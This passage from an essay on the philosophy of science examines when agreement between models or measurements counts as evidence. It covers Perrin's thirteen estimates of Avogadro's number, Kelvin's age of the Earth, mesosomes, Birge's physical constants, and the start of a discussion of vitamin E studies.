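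Harris argues that this addition doesn't help when the models contradict each other. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways, and both give a climate sensitivity above 2 degrees. If the difference matters, then barring luck, at most one model can be adequate, so the adequacy of both can't explain their agreement. If the difference doesn't matter, they were bound to agree, and the second model adds nothing. Harris concludes that someone who doesn't know whether the difference matters is no better off, and that Schupbach's account, in which a new result helps by ruling out a rival explanation, therefore can't apply.

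This last step doesn't seem to follow. Someone who is unsure can give some probability to both models being adequate and some to the result coming from how the first model treats clouds. Agreement then makes the clouds explanation less likely. Suppose a scientist has seen the first model's result and thinks it 50% likely that the treatment of clouds matters. The scientist is 80% confident of the result if clouds don't matter and 60% if they do, which averages to 70%. The second model is certain to agree if clouds don't matter, and has a 50% chance of agreeing if they do. When it agrees, the probability that clouds don't matter rises to 67%. Even if agreement adds no other support, confidence in the result rises slightly, to 73%.

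Harris also points out that agreement can be evidence even when nothing explains it. Suppose exactly one of ten people saw a murder. The witness tells the truth, and the others guess at random among five equally likely suspects. If the first person names a suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 28%. It reaches 60% if the first five people all name that suspect, and 100% if all ten do. The guesses match by coincidence, but each further answer makes it more likely that the witness is among those who have spoken.

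For models, this argument requires confidence that at least one of them is adequate. If there were a 50% chance that the room contained a witness, ten identical answers would make the suspect only 60% likely to be guilty. Modellers seldom know how much of the range of plausible models they have tried, so they can seldom estimate well the chance that at least one is adequate. Orzack and Sober's condition can be met to a degree, but meeting it is still the main difficulty.

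Confidence can also come from evidence about the shared core. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* (Lehtinen, 2018) describes how data about one consequence of a theory can support another. The theory of continental drift implied that the Earth's magnetic poles have moved. Patterns in the lava on the ocean floor supported this, and so indirectly supported another consequence of the theory, that the climate of any given place has changed over time. Similarly, if the models that produce a robust result also produce other results that match observations, those observations may support the core and therefore the robust result. Robustness analysis helps by showing that the result depends on the core and not on the simplifications.

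### What a failure of robustness teaches

Even if the models' shared core leads to a result with each of ten simplifications, it may not do so with an eleventh. That one failure would show that the core doesn't produce the result by itself. The result could still be true in the world, since the eleventh simplification may be the least realistic.

When a result disappears, the lesson depends on which assumption the modeller changed. For Kuorikoski and colleagues, if only a tractability assumption changed, the result is probably an artefact of the mathematics. If the modeller put back a cause the model had left out, that cause may matter in reality. For example, the endless cycles in predator-prey models disappear when the prey have limited resources, which suggests a reason why real populations might not cycle forever.

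Houkes and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in research on how scientists share information. Kevin Zollman's simulations suggested that a scientific community could be more likely to settle on the better theory if its members communicated less. Several other models gave the same result, but a 2018 model by Borg and colleagues, in which scientists exchange arguments, did not. The team then identified the assumptions in its model that caused the difference, which helped show what kinds of research Zollman's result applies to.

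Economists also use results that they know to be fragile. According to a theorem about auctions, several formats bring the seller the same expected revenue. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova used it as a counterexample because it holds under many changes of assumption but fails if the bidders' private information is related, as it often is. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that this failure is a finding of robustness analysis. A seller can learn from it that the choice of format may matter when bidders have related information about what the object is worth.

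## Does agreement between measurements show that unseen things exist?

Agreement between bathroom scales has an advantage over agreement between models because a scale's reading depends on the weight of the person standing on it. Nineteenth-century scientists extended this kind of reasoning to things nobody could see, including atoms and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Atoms turned out to exist and the ether didn't, so any account of why agreement is convincing has to fit both cases.

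### Whewell and Mill on consilience

Whewell thought that a theory gains much more support from explaining a new kind of fact, which he called consilience, than from explaining more facts of the kind its author had in mind. Whewell (1840) chose the name in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* because generalisations from separate classes of facts had "jumped together". Suppose an astronomer adjusts a law until it fits the orbit of Mars. A thousand more sightings of Mars will probably fit too, because the astronomer chose the law to fit that orbit. If the same law then gives the right height for the tides, that agreement cannot be a result of the adjustment, which used only the orbit of Mars.

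Whewell's main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. In the *History of the Inductive Sciences*, he listed the shape of the Earth, the tides and the precession of the equinoxes (a slow turning of the Earth's axis) among the effects that Newton traced to gravity. Newton also calculated the size of these effects, though mostly only roughly, and derived others that nobody had yet observed, such as a slight nodding of the axis. The wave theory of light supplied more examples. Whewell noted that it explained both the fringes at the edges of shadows and the coloured bands in crystals. It also connected polarisation with double refraction, in which a crystal splits one ray into two. Whewell knew of no case where consilience had favoured a hypothesis that later proved false.

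John Stuart Mill disagreed in *A System of Logic*. He argued that if light already resembles the vibrations of a fluid in many respects, one more resemblance isn't surprising. He also pointed out that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes fit all the known facts, and that others nobody has thought of may fit them equally well.

A new kind of fact can eliminate more rival theories than the first objection implies. For instance, the theory that light consists of particles had no good explanation of how two rays can meet and produce darkness. But the second objection is sound, as Brown's moving specks of stone showed.

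### Thirteen routes to one number

The standard modern example of this reasoning is Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Nineteenth-century chemists could work out that an oxygen molecule weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule, but not what either of them weighs. Perrin (1926) explained in the Nobel lecture *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* that the laws of chemistry would be the same if every atom were a thousand times lighter. Dividing 32 grams by Avogadro's number gives the actual weight of one oxygen molecule.

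The oldest method uses the viscosity of gases. When one layer of a gas slides over another, molecules move between the layers and drag the slower one along. The further they travel between collisions, the stronger the drag, so physicists could calculate this distance from the viscosity. They used the distance to work out how much area the molecules present to each other, and the volume of the condensed gas to estimate roughly how much space the molecules fill. Dividing the volume by the area gives the size of a molecule, and from that the number of them. Estimates of this number from different gases ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²², partly because the calculation assumes that molecules are round.

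Perrin's own first method relied on a comparison with the atmosphere. Oxygen at a steady temperature becomes half as dense with every 5 kilometres of height, and a heavier gas would thin out faster. Perrin supposed that tiny resin grains of equal size would spread out in water like the molecules of an extremely heavy gas. Under the microscope, their number halved with every 6 thousandths of a millimetre of height, a distance about 830 million times shorter than 5 kilometres. Each grain's weight, less its buoyancy in the water, was therefore about 830 million times that of an oxygen molecule. Perrin calculated the grain's weight from its size and density, then used it to find the weight of an oxygen molecule, which gave a value of 68 × 10²² for Avogadro's number.

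A third method is to count helium atoms. Radium gives off helium atoms at high speed, and each one makes a flash on a suitable screen or a jerk in an electrometer needle. A gram of pure radium emits 34 billion of them per second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year, and the helium that collects in that time fills 39 cubic millimetres. A gram-molecule of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so it contains about 62 × 10²² atoms. A similar experiment with polonium gave 65 × 10²².

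Perrin's book *Atoms*, which appeared in French in 1913, ends with a table of thirteen values:

| Group | Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Viscosity | 62 |
| Brownian motion | Distribution of grains by height | 68.3 |
| | Displacement of grains | 68.8 |
| | Rotation of grains | 65 |
| | Diffusion of grains | 69 |
| Uneven distribution of molecules | Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 75 |
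| | Blue of the sky | 60 (?) |
| Radiation | Light from hot bodies | 64 |
| Electricity | Charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity | Charge of the particles | 62.5 |
| | Helium produced | 64 |
| | Radium lost | 71 |
| | Energy given off | 60 |

The highest value is only 25% above the lowest. Scientists had compared separate estimates before, but less precisely. Merz (1906) reports that Lord Kelvin used four lines of reasoning in 1883 to estimate the size of molecules. They agreed only that the diameter lay within a tenfold range.

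The modern value of Avogadro's number is 60.2 × 10²². Eleven of Perrin's thirteen values are higher, and their average is about 10% too high, so some of the errors were probably not independent. All four radioactive values are proportional to the number of particles that a gram of radium emits per second, so a count that was 10% too high would have raised each of them by 10%. The Brownian motion methods had a different problem. Perrin's most careful displacement measurements gave 69 × 10²², but the grains were close to the bottom of the container. His colleague René Costantin later found that a nearby wall slows the grains down, which makes Avogadro's number look too large. Away from the walls, the result was 64 × 10²².

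All thirteen methods relied on the assumption that matter consists of molecules, atoms or ions, since otherwise there would be nothing to count. Eight also relied on the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, or on closely related reasoning. Assuming that there is a number doesn't determine what it is, so each method could still have given a different one, which makes the reasoning less circular than it sounds.

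To show this, Perrin started with the equation that each method gives, which contains Avogadro's number and some measurable quantities. Combining the equations in pairs eliminates the number and leaves twelve equations that contain only measurable quantities. One of them predicts how fast microscopic spheres will spread through water from the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron. Molecules don't appear in this equation, but Perrin warned that nobody would have found it without the idea of molecules.

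### How large would the coincidence be?

The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote, in a passage that Stegenga and Menon quote, that "such agreement would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms". Salmon treated this as an argument for a common cause. On this view, experiments on gases, resin and radium give matching results because all these materials consist of particles, much as one disease explains a patient's two symptoms.

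Nancy Cartwright adapted the argument into what Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, describes as an inference to the most probable cause. Cartwright distrusts the theoretical laws of physics, and thinks that we can accept the cause of an experimental result without accepting the laws that physicists use to describe it. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, because we can accept that molecules exist without accepting that they are hard, perfectly elastic spheres, as the kinetic theory of Perrin's time described them. But the experiments share a cause only in the loose sense that their causes are of the same kind, since the molecules in Perrin's water had no effect on the radium used in other experiments.

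We can roughly estimate how likely the agreement would be if there were no molecules. Suppose each method independently gave a random value between 40 and 120 (× 10²²), distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The chance that all thirteen values would fall within 25% of each other is about one in 19 million. If the methods within each of the table's six groups always erred together, there would be only six independent values, and the chance would be about one in 580. Even this estimate favours the sceptic, because the possible range was much wider. Perrin thought the height experiment could have given any value from zero to infinity.

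Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but it isn't the only alternative to molecules. As Mill warned, some structure that nobody has thought of might lead to the same equations, and it would predict the agreement just as well. Suppose a physicist in 1900 gave molecules a probability of 50% and such a structure 2%. Agreement among any number of methods could raise the probability of molecules to 96% at most.

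### Did Perrin prove that atoms exist?

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), Bas van Fraassen argues that philosophers have misunderstood what Perrin achieved. He holds that a good scientific theory must allow each of its important quantities to be measured, and that different measurements of the same quantity must agree. But the measurements usually assume the theory. For example, if two weights hang from a pulley, their acceleration gives the ratio of their masses only if Newton's laws apply to them. On this reading, Perrin used measurement to fix the quantities of molecular theory, as the Newtonians had done for mass, and took the existence of molecules for granted.

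Van Fraassen supports this with a new reading of the earlier sceptics. The chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas had tried to improve the atomic theory, but he gave up on it because his measurements of mercury and sulphur vapour led to inconsistent atomic weights. That was why he said in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science, though philosophers often quote the remark as a refusal to believe in unseen things. The kinetic theory later had a similar problem. If molecules were smooth, rigid spheres, the ratio between two measures of a gas's capacity to hold heat should have been 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. Physicists knew hard spheres were at best an approximation, so Perrin's results can't have shown that this version of the theory was true.

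The historical record gives less support to van Fraassen's account of Perrin's aims. In *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Coko finds that Perrin had already planned the argument in 1901, when he wrote that similar values from very different phenomena would be strong evidence for molecules. In *Atoms*, Perrin concluded that the agreement gave their existence "a probability bordering on certainty". He could still have been wrong about what his evidence showed.

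Van Fraassen accepts that the measurements could have disagreed, and a better reply to him starts there. Dumas's measurements did disagree, even though he too assumed that atoms exist. A realist can explain why Perrin's agreed by saying that a gram-molecule really does contain a definite number of molecules, which each method could measure approximately. Van Fraassen can explain why physicists wanted agreement and why they stopped looking for alternatives once they had it, but not why they got it, and he doesn't think science must always provide such an explanation. Most people who use agreement as evidence in ordinary life wouldn't be satisfied with that.

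Chen and Hricko argue in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that by finding how many particles a given amount of a substance contains, Perrin gave good reason to believe in atoms and molecules as separate, unseen particles, but in nothing more specific. They think his result can't confirm the kinetic theory, because he used that theory as a tool. This is right about a single measurement. But when methods that rely on different theories agree, a serious error in one of the theories would probably have made their results disagree. Coko therefore seems right that the agreement also supports the assumptions behind each method. But it supports only the assumptions that affected the results. For example, the height method would have given the same value whatever the shape of a water molecule, so the agreement doesn't support any claim about that shape.

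Robert Hudson questions whether Perrin relied on agreement at all. He thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, the distribution of grains by height, and used it to check the others. Coko's history contains some evidence for this. Perrin called the height method "direct and susceptible to an unlimited precision". In 1908, Victor Henri filmed moving grains and found that they didn't obey Einstein's formula for their displacement. Perrin trusted his height experiments and suspected an error in the formula. He and his students then measured about 3,000 displacements of grains whose size they knew, and got 70.5 × 10²², exactly the value that the height method was giving at the time.

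But the height method couldn't have served as the standard on its own, because it depended on the assumption that a visible grain behaves like a giant molecule. Perrin defended this assumption by pointing out that the result matched the value from gases. He also said it was lucky that other researchers had made most of their measurements at the same time as his, without knowing each other's results. That would hardly have mattered if he had only been checking their methods against his own. The two matching results of 70.5 were both about 17% too high, which also shows the danger of trusting one method too much.

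### The ether

Whewell thought that the wave theory explained light as completely as gravitation explained the solar system. Most nineteenth-century physicists assumed that the waves were vibrations of the ether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and failed, and physicists gradually abandoned it after Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan used the ether theory as a leading example of a successful theory about something that doesn't exist. Newton's theory of gravitation fared only somewhat better, because general relativity replaced his force of gravity with the curvature of space and time.

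This case makes Mill's first objection look much stronger. The mathematics of waves applies to light whether or not a fluid carries the waves, so the theory kept succeeding with new wave effects. Van Fraassen can also accept the case easily, since he holds that a theory can fit everything we observe even if its unseen entities don't exist.

Some realists reply that we should believe only the parts of a theory that its successes depended on. Stathis Psillos, for example, proposed believing the parts that were indispensable to a successful new prediction. The predictions about light needed waves that vibrate across the direction of the ray, but they didn't need a material medium. But this is much easier to see in hindsight, because physicists at the time could hardly imagine a wave without a medium. Chen and Hricko note that critics have found counterexamples to later versions of Psillos's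 rule in the history of medicine and chemistry.

Another reply is that the ether never had the kind of support that Perrin found for molecules. Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, separates consilience from robustness and uses Perrin's thirteen methods as the example of robustness. Perrin's methods all measured the same quantity, which consilience doesn't require. Under the wave theory, physicists could likewise measure the wavelength of yellow light from the fringes around shadows, the colours of thin films, or the pattern from a finely ruled grating, and the results agreed. They had no such agreeing measurements for the density or stiffness of the ether, which physics has since dropped while keeping wavelengths.

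A physicist in 1880 could have noticed this difference without knowing the outcome, so it is more useful than a rule that works only in hindsight. It still isn't a guarantee, because separate calculations can agree on a wrong number, as Victorian estimates of the Earth's age did. A number can also remain in use after scientists revise their idea of what it measures. Physicists still use Avogadro's number, but the particles it counts are not hard spheres, and Perrin ended *Atoms* by saying that the atom was no longer the indivisible object of the original theory.

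## How have several lines of evidence been wrong together?

By 1900, scientists had estimated the age of the Earth from its own heat, the Sun's heat, the Moon's orbit, layers of rock and the salt in the sea. Most of the estimates were between 20 million and 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which is 45 times the top of that range.

| Evidence | Date | Estimate (millions of years) |
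|---|---|---|
| Thickness of rock layers | 1860 | up to 96 |
| Cooling of the Earth | 1862 | 20–400 |
| Heat of the Sun | 1860s | probably under 100 |
| Tidal history of the Moon | around 1880 | at least 56 |
| Cooling of the Earth, with new data | 1897 | 20–40 |
| Salt in the sea | 1898 | 80–90 |

### Kelvin's cooling Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, started from the fact that rock gets hotter with depth, which means that the Earth is losing heat. He assumed that the planet had solidified from a molten state at one temperature throughout, and had then cooled by conduction alone. Cooling spreads inwards slowly, taking four times as long to reach twice the depth. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness shows how long the cooling has lasted:

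age = T² ÷ (πκG²)

T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, which Kelvin took as 3,900°C. G is the rise in temperature with depth, which he took as 36°C per kilometre. κ is the rock's thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through it. With a typical κ of 1.2 square millimetres per second, these values give an age of about 100 million years.

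Measurements of G varied widely from place to place, and nobody knew much about the properties of hot rock, so Kelvin gave a range for the Earth's age. In *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* (1897), he recalled it as 20 million to 400 million years, though histories often give the lower limit as 24 million.

In the same lecture, Kelvin explained why he had since narrowed the range. He had chosen a high melting point for rock to avoid underestimating the age. Carl Barus then showed by experiment that a typical basalt is completely liquid at 1,200°C. The calculated age depends on the square of this temperature, so this correction alone would reduce 100 million years to less than 10 million. The American geologist Clarence King allowed for the effect of pressure on the melting point and got 24 million years. Kelvin's own calculation gave much the same answer, and he settled on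 20 to 40 million years, probably nearer to 20 million.

Better data had moved the estimate of the Earth's age further from the truth. In *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (*American Scientist*, 2007), the geophysicists England, Molnar and Richter found that Kelvin's method still gives only 24 million to 96 million years with the best modern inputs, so the error was in the model.

### Perry's objection and the story about radioactivity

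John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the error before anyone knew about radioactivity. He wrote in 1895 that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and examined the assumptions instead.

Perry supposed that only a thin outer shell of the Earth is solid, and that the material below it flows and mixes. The cooled layer would then stop thickening at the bottom of the shell, and the whole interior would supply heat to the surface. With a shell 50 kilometres thick, the observed rise in temperature with depth fits any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

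A rough calculation shows where this figure comes from. A rise of 36°C per kilometre through 50 kilometres of rock implies an interior at 1,800°C. If the shell's thickness is L and the Earth's radius is R, the time the interior takes to cool from T₀ to T₁ is

time = (LR ÷ 3κ) × ln(T₀ ÷ T₁)

Cooling from 3,900°C to 1,800°C takes about 2.2 billion years. Kelvin's model gives a much shorter time because conduction through solid rock can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres in 100 million years.

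Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because studies of tides in the solid Earth showed that its outer 1,500 kilometres are as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. He alluded to one of Kelvin's favourite demonstrations, in which corks rise and bullets sink through seemingly solid shoemaker's wax over a year. In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), Kelvin responded instead to Perry's argument that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. He cited new experiments in which the conductivity of basalt and marble did not increase with temperature. This was a good reply about conductivity, but it didn't answer the argument about flow.

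England and colleagues argue that radioactive heat, which Kelvin didn't know about and which is usually said to have refuted him, would barely have changed his estimate of the Earth's age. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 that radioactive decay releases heat, and it supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth. But this heat is produced throughout the 2,900 kilometres of the mantle, and in Kelvin's model only the outer 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle's volume, could affect the temperature near the surface. If the radioactive sources were spread evenly, those in this outer layer would supply about 2.5% of the present heat flow and raise an estimate of 100 million years to about 105 million. England and colleagues say that a careful calculation using the actual distribution would not overturn Kelvin's conclusion either.

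Radioactivity settled the age of the Earth by providing a way to date rocks. According to *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century*, the first of these dates soon overturned Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age, and Clair Patterson announced the modern figure of 4.5 billion years in 1953.

### The Sun, the Moon, rock layers and salt

Kelvin's estimate for the Sun did fail because he didn't know about nuclear energy. The only source he knew of that was large enough was gravity, which heats a cloud of matter as it contracts. For a uniform sphere, dividing the energy released by the rate at which the Sun gives off energy gives

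age = 3GM² ÷ (5RL)

G is the gravitational constant, and M, R and L are the Sun's mass, radius and power output. Modern values give about 19 million years, or somewhat more if the Sun is denser at its centre. In the 1860s, Kelvin thought the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly less than 500 million. The Sun has lasted much longer because it gets its energy from fusing hydrogen into helium.

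George Darwin, the son of Charles, used the tides to calculate a minimum age for the Earth. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation and pushes the Moon outwards. He traced this process back to when the Moon was close to the Earth and found that, even with friction at its most effective strength, it must have taken at least about 56 million years. That result is consistent with an age of 4.5 billion years. The mistake was to treat the minimum as an estimate of the Earth's age.

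Geologists could estimate how long the known rock layers took to form by dividing their total thickness by the rate at which new layers form. If 30 kilometres of rock had built up at 0.3 millimetres a year, it would have taken 100 million years. John Phillips used this method in 1860 to estimate that life on Earth was between 38 million and 96 million years old. In 1895, William Sollas put the start of the Cambrian period, when fossils become abundant, at probably less than 17 million years ago. The Cambrian began about 540 million years ago. The method left out rock that had worn away and long periods when no layers formed, and geologists could make little sense of the oldest rocks, which have few visible fossils.

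The Irish geologist John Joly assumed that the sea was originally fresh and that rivers had supplied its sodium at a steady rate. The sea contains about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ tonnes of sodium. If rivers add 170 million tonnes a year, that amount would take 88 million years to build up, and Joly estimated between 80 million and 90 million. But sodium also leaves the sea, in salt deposits and through reactions with rock on the sea floor. Dividing the sea's sodium by the yearly supply therefore gives roughly how long sodium stays in the sea, not the sea's age. Linda Hall Library's *John Joly* (2021) reports that Joly defended the method all his life and never accepted an age above 300 million years.

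### Why the errors agreed

Estimates can be wrong together for several reasons. They may share a false assumption, or contain different errors in the same direction. Their ranges may be so wide that they would probably overlap anyway. Or the people making the estimates may adjust them towards a figure they already trust. All four probably played some part in the estimates of the Earth's age, but not equally.

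Two separate mistakes led Kelvin to similar ages for the Earth and the Sun. King wrote that this agreement "certainly strengthens the physical case". Both calculations wrongly assumed that no undiscovered source of energy existed, but this shared error doesn't explain the agreement. Correcting it changes the Sun's age enormously but barely changes the result for the cooling Earth, which was wrong because Kelvin ignored flow inside the planet.

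Kelvin's cooling calculation and his argument from the Earth's shape shared another assumption, that the Earth doesn't flow over long periods, and this one did more damage. A spinning liquid planet bulges at the equator, and it bulges more the faster it spins. Tidal friction is slowing the Earth, and at the rate Kelvin used, it would have been spinning twice as fast 7.2 billion years ago. If it had solidified then and kept its shape, the equator would now be a belt of dry land far above the polar seas. He concluded that the Earth was certainly not solid 5 billion years ago, and probably not 1 billion years ago. Perry's point about slowly flowing rock undermined both this argument and the cooling calculation.

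George Darwin's calculation, by contrast, treated the Earth as a very thick fluid that yields to the tides, so it conflicted with an assumption behind the cooling estimate, even though its result seemed to support that estimate. Someone who compared only the final numbers would have missed the conflict.

So many of the errors made the Earth seem too young because of how the methods worked. Most of them divided an amount by a rate, and anything the scientist didn't know about was missing from the amount, which made the age too low. Kelvin left out most of the heat in the Earth's interior and the nuclear energy in the Sun. Joly left out the sodium that the sea had already lost, and geologists left out the rock that had worn away. Scientists are more likely to overlook something that exists than to count something that doesn't, so methods of this kind can all be biased in the same direction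 without sharing a premise. A researcher can test for this by asking what each method would miss and which way the omission would move the answer.

An error in the assumed rate can make an estimated age too high or too low. Charles Darwin assumed that the sea wears away cliffs at an inch per century, so he estimated that erosion had taken 300 million years to shape the Weald, a region of southern England. The rocks he was discussing are less than half that old.

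The early ranges were also too wide for their overlap to mean much. Suppose a worthless method gave a random age between 1 million and 10 billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. Its answer would fall within Kelvin's range of 20 million to 400 million years about a third of the time. George Darwin's minimum of 56 million years would have contradicted Kelvin's range only if it had been above 400 million. By comparison, Perrin's 13 values for Avogadro's number all lay within 25% of each other.

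When Kelvin narrowed his range to 20–40 million years, it no longer agreed with most of the other estimates. It was below George Darwin's minimum and less than half of Joly's figure. By 1900, scientists therefore had evidence that at least one of the methods was wrong, but not that all of them gave ages that were much too low. Kelvin's earlier, wider range had also missed the true age, because it allowed for uncertainty in the measurements but not in the assumption that the Earth had cooled by conduction alone.

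### Did geologists follow Kelvin?

Accounts of how geologists responded to Kelvin differ, even when they come from the same people. In *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007), England and colleagues describe geologists' opposition as virtually unanimous. In their American Scientist article, they say that geologists came to accept a finite age and made estimates as wrong as Kelvin's, or worse. Other historians describe late-nineteenth-century estimates scattered around 100 million years, a figure that many geologists accepted.

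These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the idea of a limit from the particular limits Kelvin proposed. In 1867, the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that geological history could have lasted 10 billion years. In the 1890s, the president of the British Association's geology section answered calls to "hurry up" by demanding more time. By 1902, the geologist Archibald Geikie was giving a figure close to 100 million. Geikie (1902) also reported that Kelvin now preferred about 20 million, but didn't adopt that figure for the geological evidence. Most geologists seem to have given up unlimited time and accepted something near 100 million years, but resisted Kelvin's later reductions. Sollas was an exception, with his estimate of 17 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

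It is harder to tell whether geologists adjusted their calculations to fit Kelvin's. Phillips published his 96 million years in 1860, two years before Kelvin's paper on the cooling Earth, so he can't have copied that result. But the method left plenty of room for adjustment. Phillips thought cliffs wear away at an inch a year, 100 times faster than Charles Darwin had assumed. Another geologist, Joseph Beete Jukes, thought the erosion of the Weald could have taken anything from 3 million to 30 billion years. Geikie admitted there seemed to be no reliable standard for measuring such periods, but still arrived at a figure close to Kelvin's.

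Geologists had so much freedom in choosing a rate that one who already believed in 100 million years could easily have found a rate that gave that figure. This is a reason to give the later geological estimates less weight, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose a rate for that purpose. Not every reduction was due to Kelvin. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *How old is the earth?* explains that Charles Darwin halved his estimate for the Weald after a critical book review. Kelvin's limits troubled him later.

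The influence of Kelvin's figure is clearer in how scientists received new work. Geologists and physicists widely praised Joly's calculation, which wrongly supported an age of about 100 million years, but largely ignored Perry's correct argument that the Earth could be billions of years old. England and colleagues suggest that scientists ignored Perry partly out of deference to Kelvin, and partly because Perry was reluctant to press the point and the mathematics was difficult.

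### Mesosomes

Several lines of evidence also misled biologists into believing in mesosomes, supposed membrane structures inside bacteria, and these errors had a more direct common cause. The microbiologist Philip Fitz-James named mesosomes in 1960, after seeing them in cells he had preserved in several ways. He also reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Other researchers then found them in more species and spent years trying to work out what they did.

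The inside of an electron microscope is a vacuum, so researchers had to prepare cells before looking at them, usually by preserving them with chemicals, most often osmium tetroxide. Some researchers then set the cells in resin and cut them into thin slices, while others froze them and broke them open. Later experiments showed that the preserving chemicals damaged the membranes and produced the mesosomes (*Experiment in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By the mid-1980s, microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes weren't real.

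Philosophers disagree about how varied the original evidence for mesosomes was. Stegenga and Menon say that Fitz-James used light microscopes as well as electron microscopes, and that biochemists purified mesosomes for testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that bacteria were too small for light microscopy to show mesosomes, and that nobody managed to isolate them. If the encyclopedia is right, the evidence came from a narrower set of methods than it seemed to. Even if Stegenga and Menon are right, using more kinds of microscope could not correct for damage done during preparation.

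Culp and Hudson disagree about why biologists stopped believing in mesosomes. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen had argued that the case discredits agreement between methods as a test of what is real, since images from a variety of techniques had supported mesosomes for 15 years. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, responds that biologists believed in mesosomes while the more varied evidence favoured them, and gave them up when the more varied evidence was against them. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, replies that biologists judged whether each process for producing images was reliable, and that agreement between methods mattered little.

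Hudson's account fits the last stage better. Nobody has a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more varied, but an experiment can show whether a chemical creates the structure. Varying the methods still helped, because mesosomes failed to appear under some conditions, which made biologists suspect the preparation. Varying the step that so many earlier studies had shared helped most.

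### Physical constants

Physicists have made similar errors with quantities they can measure very precisely. In 1929, Raymond Birge collected six determinations of Planck's constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency. The methods relied on evidence as different as atomic spectra, X-rays in crystals and the radiation from hot bodies. The results agreed well, and Birge combined them into a value of (6.547 ± 0.008) × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The modern value is 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴, so he was wrong by about ten times his stated margin.

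Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, explains that all six methods depended on the charge of the electron, e. In the method that used atomic spectra, Planck's constant h came from the equation

h³ = 2π²e⁵ ÷ (R × c² × e/m)

Here R is a constant that physicists measure from spectra, c is the speed of light, and e/m is the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, which they measured separately. A 1% error in e therefore causes an error of about 1.7% in h. The accepted value of e was about 0.7% too low, mainly because Robert Millikan had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air in his oil-drop experiment. That makes h about 1.2% too low, which accounts for almost the whole error. Further methods that used the same value of e would have been like the extra experts who relied on the museum's doubtful reference picture.

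Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), compared published values of several constants with the best modern ones. According to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft report for the US Climate Change Science Program, they found that the recommended range for the speed of light excluded the modern value for about 25 years. They found the same pattern for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron. The recommended ranges were supposed to allow for every source of uncertainty, so the pattern shows that physicists were overconfident, but it doesn't show why in each case. Either a shared input, such as the value used for the electron's charge, or a habit of checking surprising results more carefully than expected ones is enough to produce it.

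Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 but the accepted value is 90. Each laboratory's measurements are unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If every laboratory keeps looking for mistakes and measuring again until its result is within 10 of the accepted value, the published results will average about 93. Other laboratories that do the same will seem to confirm a figure that is too low, even though their instruments have no fault in common.

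Birge's 1929 treatment of speed-of-light values from three methods shows how a trusted result can influence the agreement among measurements. He most trusted Albert Michelson's value of 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second. He excluded a value of 299,700 ± 30, measured from electric waves along wires, partly because it disagreed with Michelson's. The third value, from a comparison of electrical units, was originally 299,710, but Bokulich and Bocchi show in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that Birge used a corrected value of 299,790.

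Birge may have had good reasons for both decisions, and the modern value, 299,792.5, lies just inside Michelson's range. But the three original results had not agreed, so the agreement between the remaining two was weaker evidence than it appeared. To avoid this problem, some physicists now hide the final number from themselves until they have finished looking for mistakes, so they can't stop as soon as it matches the accepted value.

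## How does epidemiology combine studies with different biases?

Birge's six values for Planck's constant agreed because they shared a wrong figure for the electron's charge. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, had a similar problem with vitamin E. Their studies shared an error because people who take vitamins differ in other ways from people who don't.

### Vitamin E and heart disease

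*Vitamin E consumption and the risk of coronary heart disease in men* (Rimm et al., 1993) followed 39,910 American male health professionals for four years. Men who got more than 60 units of vitamin E a day had a 36% lower risk of heart disease (a relative risk of 0.64) than men who got under 7.5 units. Men who had taken at least 100 units a day as supplements for two years or more had a relative risk of 0.63 compared with men who took none. A similar study of 87,245 female nurses found a relative risk of 0.66 for the fifth who consumed the most vitamin E.

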